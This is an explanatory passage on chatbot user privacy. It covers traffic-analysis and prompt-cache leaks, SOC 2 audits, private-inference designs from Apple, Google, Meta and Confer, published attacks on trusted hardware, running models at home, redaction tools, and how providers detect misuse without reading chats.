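Their sample is too small to support that for a whole country's traffic. Even if the software had made no mistakes on the 11,700 harmless questions, a standard statistical rule allows a true error rate as high as 3 in 11,700, or about 1 in 3,900. For every 10,000 ordinary conversations and one real target, it could then raise two or three false alarms and would catch the target at most a fifth of the time. An internet provider that monitored millions of users this way might flag mostly innocent people. The true error rate could also be far lower, and more training data would probably improve the software.

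Anyone who can watch network traffic, such as an employer, an internet provider or a government, can learn that someone is using a chatbot, when, and roughly how long the replies are. An ordinary thief usually lacks this access. If the observer has prepared and the service has no defences, they may also learn that a conversation is probably about a particular subject. A probable match would be poor evidence in a fair trial, but it could be enough for a police force that wants a list of people who may have asked about an illegal protest.

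### What the defences cost

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added protection after the researchers contacted them, but some other providers didn't act. OpenAI and Microsoft attach a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft tested the change on its own service and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk there.

Padding each piece of a reply with a few dozen extra characters makes little difference to its size, because the piece already carries far more technical information than text. Padding disguises the sizes of the pieces but not their timing. Sending the pieces in groups blurs both. If a model writes 50 pieces a second and the server sends them ten at a time, new words appear every fifth of a second, which most readers would hardly notice. Holding back a complete reply of 500 pieces would hide the most,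 but its total length and time would still show, and the user would look at a blank screen for ten seconds. Sending decoy messages hides the rhythm but adds traffic. The researchers tested padding, grouping and decoys, and each made the attack less accurate without defeating it.

A VPN relays a user's traffic through an encrypted connection, which makes it harder for whoever runs the local network, such as a café owner, to distinguish her chatbot traffic from her other traffic. The VPN company can then see that she connects to the chatbot, so a VPN helps only if she trusts that company more than the café owner.

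### Caches that several customers share

If customers share a provider's cache, one customer can learn something about another's prompt without intercepting network traffic. The cache stores intermediate results from earlier prompts, so a prompt that begins the same way as an earlier one gets a faster answer. A fast answer therefore suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

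Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford checked 17 API providers for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They sent prompts from one account, then sent matching and non-matching prompts from another, and tested statistically whether the matching ones came back faster than chance would explain. Seven providers shared a cache among all their customers, including OpenAI for a model that converts text into numbers for searching. The team told the companies before publishing, and at least five made changes. OpenAI now states in its documentation that it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations.

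The leak is narrow because an outsider can use the timing only to confirm a guess, which must match the opening of the prompt largely word for word. Nobody could realistically reconstruct the biopsy report this way. An outsider could more easily test for a form letter or a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, since their wording is more predictable and many prompts may start with them.

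Keeping a separate cache for each customer stops strangers from using the cache to test guesses about each other's prompts. Colleagues whose employer has a single cache can still do so in principle. Separate caches also mean that when two customers send the same opening, the provider repeats some computation and the second customer waits slightly longer for an answer.

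## Technical protection that does not rely on the provider's word

The Stanford researchers could test for shared caches from their own computers, but outsiders can check very few of a provider's promises this way. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for answering AI requests in data centres, gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that many online services use to remove the TLS encryption and distribute requests among servers. An engineer fixing a fault there could accidentally log thousands of people's requests, and no outside researcher could tell.

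### Promises, audits and technical limits

When a provider says it deletes chats after 30 days, users have only its promise. An auditor can check how well the provider follows its own procedures, but the provider could still keep the chats if it chose to. A technical limit removes that choice, for example by ensuring that the provider never has the key needed to read the chats.

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's safeguards against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add subjects such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the safeguards on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that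 time and check whether each promptly lost access to the servers.

An audit report such as a SOC 2 is useful evidence that a company isn't careless, but it leaves a lot untested. The auditor works from the company's own description of the system, which the company can limit to certain products. OpenAI has offered SOC 2 reports on its API and business plans, so they may not cover a ChatGPT Plus subscriber's chats. The auditor checks samples and doesn't normally read all the code or search every disk for forgotten copies. If the company's rules let reviewers read flagged chats, a clean report may mean only that authorized reviewers read them.

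### How private inference works

Private inference means running the model inside a trusted execution environment, or sealed area of a processor. Suppose the woman with the biopsy report uses such a service on her phone. In simplified form, and combining Apple's design with the one in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), this is what happens:

1. Her phone asks for a machine. A relay run by another company hides her internet address, and an anonymous token shows that she may use the service.
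2. The machine creates a pair of keys inside the sealed area. Its hardware signs an attestation containing the public key and a fingerprint of the software. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the software, and changing one character of the software changes the string.
3. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is in a public log. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
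4. The phone encrypts the report and her question so that only that machine can decrypt them. (Apple's phones encrypt to a small group of machines, in case one is busy.)
5. The machine decrypts the text, runs the model, returns an encrypted reply and deletes everything.

Because the hardware signs the key and the fingerprint together, a server can't present another machine's attestation with its own key. The log stops the company from secretly sending one user's requests to a special version of the software, because that user's phone would reject any version that isn't listed.

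Apple's servers have no remote login and no general logging tool, so an engineer can't browse requests while fixing a fault. They also create new disk encryption keys at every restart and don't keep the old ones. If a program writes part of a user's biopsy report to disk by mistake, the next restart makes it unreadable.

### Four services compared

Apple, Google and Meta use private inference for particular features of their phones and apps. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, uses it for ordinary conversations. Goodin (2026) reports in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* that Confer runs entirely on open-source software, including the language models. The entry for Google draws on Google's *Private AI Compute* and on an audit by the security firm NCC Group, which *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang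 and colleagues, 2025) summarises.

| Service | Main uses | What outsiders can inspect | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | All production software in the form that machines run; some source code; a test version for researchers' own Macs | Most source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | Some Pixel phone features, such as suggestions and summaries of recordings | Fingerprints of the server software, as of November 2025 | The programs behind many of those fingerprints |
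| Meta Private Processing | Summaries of WhatsApp messages and writing suggestions | Programs, for eligible researchers; the list of approved processors | Models and the standing instructions given to them |
| Confer | General chat | The source code | The design of the chips |

Google's entry is the weakest because a list of fingerprints lets an expert confirm that two servers run the same program, but not find out what the program does. Google told the auditors that it planned to let experts inspect more. Apple has offered rewards starting at $50,000 to people who find serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

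Sealed hardware no longer has to slow a chatbot down much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 per cent of their speed. Standard software lost 30 to 40 per cent, mainly because every instruction sent to the graphics chip took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions for each step of a reply, protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions cut the slowdown to 4 per cent.

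Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but an academic group, Hazy Research, found a similar one on older chips. Its *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports a delay of just under 1 per cent for a large model reading long prompts.

Users give up more in features. Because the server keeps nothing, WhatsApp resends the earlier messages with every request. Meta also turns off caching between requests, so the server has to repeat some computation. Confer's free version allows 20 messages a day and five active chats, and unlimited use costs $35 a month, according to Particle.news' *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*. Its users also can't choose ChatGPT's or Claude's models, because Confer runs only models whose weights anyone can download.

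The provider can't train on these chats either. *PCC* (2024), a commentary on Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if the system answers questions without ever learning from them.

### Is the hardware sound?

A company's claim that "even we cannot read it" depends on the hardware being sound, the company running the software it published, someone checking that software, and the app doing what the company says it does.

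Chipmakers promise only limited protection against the cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology that Meta uses, explains that customers don't have to trust the cloud company's software or its administrators. They do have to trust whoever houses the machine, which is usually the cloud company itself, not to attack it physically.

Such an attack costs less than most people assumed. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted data passing through. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

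The attack works because, on the Intel processors the researchers tested, writing the same value to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers made a table of known values and their encrypted forms, then recorded the encrypted data the processor fetched while signing an attestation and looked it up in the table. This gave them the secret key that Intel's attestations depend on, from a machine with every update installed. They could then sign a false attestation for any software on any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own, and ran a chatbot's interface that passed the checks with no protection.

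Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no software update could change the memory encryption in current processors. Shortly before, researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities had presented Battering RAM, an attack on older memory that uses a device costing less than €50. SecurityWeek reported that the chipmakers did not seem concerned about that attack either.

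The replies are consistent with what the chipmakers had always said, and a burglar would struggle to reach a server in one of Meta's data centres. But "even we" refers to Meta itself, which has access to the servers and can afford the $1,000. It has no easy way to carry out the attack secretly, or to choose whose messages it gets, because the relay and the anonymous tokens hide which machine is handling which person's request.

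Apple takes physical attacks more seriously than the chipmakers do. Before sealing each server, it photographs the components in high resolution and adds a tamper-detection switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks. In 2026 it extended the system to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestations for the most sensitive components there depend on at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to fake one. Apple controls the software and Google the building, so neither company controls both. Apple phased in the protections over a summer preview, so the earliest requests may not have had all of them.

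Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports on Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. While an AMD server starts up, its operator can misconfigure the routes that data takes to memory, then read the protected memory and forge attestations. AMD has issued updates for flaws of this kind, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026).

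Shen and Qin found a problem that updates can't easily repair. Each AMD chip has a permanent secret, which it scrambles repeatedly with a one-way function to make a different signing key for each version of its internal software. Newer versions get fewer rounds of scrambling. In simplified form, version 10's key takes 245 rounds and version 11's takes 244, so someone who breaks into version 10 can't undo a round to get the newer key. On AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with this protection, Shen and Qin used an old flaw to load their own code and extract the original secret. With it, they could sign attestations for any version, including ones that had fixed the flaw.

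AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack starts from a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This is a poor answer, since separate keys are meant to protect updated machines from old vulnerabilities. A cautious service can refuse to trust that generation of chips, but its users wouldn't normally know to ask whether it does.

Graphics chips are another weak point. Meta acknowledges that neither the memory on its Nvidia H100 chips nor the links between the chips are encrypted, but it considers both hard to tap because of their speed and packaging. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt the links. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* explains that independent researchers find Nvidia's protection difficult to examine because the system is proprietary and very complex.

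### Is the published software what runs?

An attestation vouches only for what went into the fingerprint. Before Meta launched Private Processing, it hired Trail of Bits to look for flaws. The firm found 28, eight of them serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several in which a user's phone would have accepted the attestation although an attacker could read her messages:

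- The system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used one of them to load extra code that copied every message.
- The fingerprint left out the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is attached. An attacker could have listed a fake device and given it access to protected memory.
- The phone believed the processor's own account of which security updates it had, so a compromised processor could simply lie.
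- The attestation didn't include a random number from the phone. Someone who broke into one machine once could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server.

Meta fixed all four. In total, it fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed with written explanations. Trail of Bits blames the flaws on Meta's implementation, not on the idea of sealed hardware, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. That is probably right, but users depend on the implementation. Without the audit, WhatsApp could have launched a service whose privacy claim was false even though its attestations looked perfect.

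Google's design requires users to trust the company more. In the version that NCC Group examined, the phone encrypts its request to a key it already knows, and a central Google system called Borg Prime checks the servers' attestations on the phone's behalf. The auditors concluded that this protects well against rogue administrators. Google could still expose user data to outsiders if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", for example by making Borg Prime approve an altered server. Google also designs the chips that run the model, and the auditors note that any maker of such chips could build in a way to extract data. Google could therefore fairly claim only that no single employee can read what users type.

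### Does anyone check it?

A public log is useful only if somebody compares the listed software with the company's description of what the software does. Apple publishes each version within 90 days of logging it, so a harmful version could in principle run for weeks before researchers could inspect it. But that version would leave permanent evidence, which should deter a company with a reputation to protect.

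Paid audits go deeper but are limited in time and scope. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) covers 12 weeks of work that ended in August 2025. Meta releases a new version of the underlying system image about once a week, so it has probably released dozens since then. NCC Group spent 100 working days on Google's system, but its assignment excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that runs the sealed servers.

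An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps Meta's log, but the log is a simple list without the mathematical structure that lets anyone prove that nobody has removed an entry. To check the system fully, researchers would also need to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but that it remains difficult.

Court orders are another reason it matters who can check the software. Private inference leaves no old conversations for a court to demand, but a court might order the company to change the software. In 2016, an American court ordered Apple to write a program to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after unlocking the phone another way. If a court gave such an order about Private Cloud Compute, Apple would have to put the altered version in its public log before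 phones would use it. Judging by the 2025 audit, Google could comply with a similar order without the phone detecting the change.

### Is the app honest?

The app on the user's phone checks the attestation, but it can also read her question before encrypting it, so a dishonest app could send a copy anywhere. Meta writes both WhatsApp and the software on its sealed servers, so someone who doesn't trust Meta at all gains little from this protection.

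Smaller mistakes in an app can matter too. One of the 28 problems Trail of Bits found was that the app might log sensitive data on the phone. A thief who unlocked the phone could then read that data without attacking the server.

Apps from an app store are easier to check than websites because large numbers of people install the same file, which researchers can inspect. A website sends its code again at every visit and could send one person a different version. Someone using a private chatbot in a browser therefore has to trust the site, and any tracker it has loaded, at each visit.

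A private service may also have to send some data outside its sealed hardware. WhatsApp's service can search the web, for example, and a search engine must be able to read a query to answer it. If the woman with the biopsy report asks about a new lymphoma trial, the search terms leave the sealed hardware, though Meta applies safeguards to them.

### Computing on encrypted data

Two cryptographic methods avoid the need to trust the hardware. With *fully homomorphic encryption*, the server computes on encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer without having the key. With *multi-party computation*, several companies each hold a scrambled share of the question and can read the question only if enough of them cooperate.

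Both remain far too slow for a chatbot. Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* (2023) that three servers took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, which was small even then. An ordinary server might produce 50 tokens a second, about 15,000 times as fast. At PUMA's speed, a 300-token reply would take 25 hours. Researchers have since found faster methods, but Anderson and colleagues still judged in November 2025 that homomorphic encryption was "many orders of magnitude" too slow for chatbots and that splitting the work among companies was infeasible in practice.

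### Running a model at home

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can run it on her own computer, disconnected from the internet. The provider then has no record of what she types for its reviewers to read or a court to demand. She can test this protection herself by unplugging the network cable and checking that the model still runs.

Memory is the main limit on running a model on one's own computer. A common compressed format takes half a byte per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The computer has to read all 4 gigabytes for every token it writes. If its memory can deliver 100 gigabytes a second, it can write at most 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A 70-billion-parameter model would need 35 gigabytes, and the same machine would write fewer than three tokens a second.

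Some larger models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. MiniMax-M2.7, which Asad and Grunseid included in their tests, has 229 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion for each token. It could generate text quickly on a fast desktop, but it still needs about 115 gigabytes of memory to load. The strongest open-weight models are even larger. They trail the best closed models by only some months, but open-weight models that fit on a laptop are much weaker. A confident mistake about a biopsy report could do the user more harm than having the chat stored by a provider.

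The history on a home computer still needs protecting from infostealers, from anyone who knows the password and from police who seize the machine.

### Removing personal details before sending

A simpler option is to remove identifying details before typing a question into an ordinary chatbot. The vet from Aldermere could ask, "How do I tell my business partners that I'm seriously ill?" The answer would be nearly as useful to her, because the advice doesn't depend on her town or type of cancer.

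Software can do this automatically, but the results depend heavily on the test. In *Casper* (2024), Chun Jie Chong and colleagues report that their browser extension detected personal identifiers with 98.5 per cent accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9 per cent. They tested it on 4,000 artificial prompts, which are probably tidier than what people actually type.

*PAPILLON* (Li Siyan and colleagues, 2024) tests a system in which a small model on the user's side rewrites each question to remove private details, sends it to a stronger hosted model, and uses the reply to write the final answer. On real questions, the best version kept the answers good for 85.5 per cent of questions but still passed on 7.5 per cent of the private details. If each detail leaked independently at that rate, a prompt with ten of them would leak at least one slightly more than half the time.

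Removing names doesn't make someone anonymous, as Wen and Li found with their masked interviews. Some questions also can't be answered without personal details. A chatbot can't explain a biopsy report without the findings, and it may need the patient's age. The best a patient can do is delete her name, date of birth and hospital number, and accept that the rest goes to the provider.

### Misuse that the provider can't see

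If a provider can't read conversations, it can't notice that somebody is planning an attack. Designers mostly deal with this by running the filters inside the sealed hardware. Google's safety module there checks replies against Google's policies before they go back to the phone. Meta runs classifiers on some requests and hides how much traffic goes to them, because a change in that traffic might reveal the result. The service can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or show a helpline to someone who writes about suicide, without anyone at the company finding out.

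Filters like these do little to stop the thief at the bank, whose requests looked harmless individually. To detect the threat, the service would have to connect one person's requests over a week, which the anonymous tokens that protect ordinary users prevent. Staff also cannot report a threat to the police if they never see it.

The sealed software could send out a short warning, as the scanners that OpenAI and Anthropic offered businesses in 2026 do. Attestation would let outsiders confirm that the warning contained a category and none of the user's text. But a category can be sensitive too, and a government could demand new ones. In 2021, Apple proposed having iPhones compare photos with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Critics warned that governments would try to add other pictures to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan.

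Reading Confer users' chats would stop few determined criminals, because anyone can download the kind of models Confer runs and use them at home. Summaries of WhatsApp messages are also of little use to attackers. The objection is strongest for the most capable closed models, which attackers can't get elsewhere, and Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers those models. ChatGPT, Claude and the main Gemini app don't appear to offer consumers private inference for ordinary chats.
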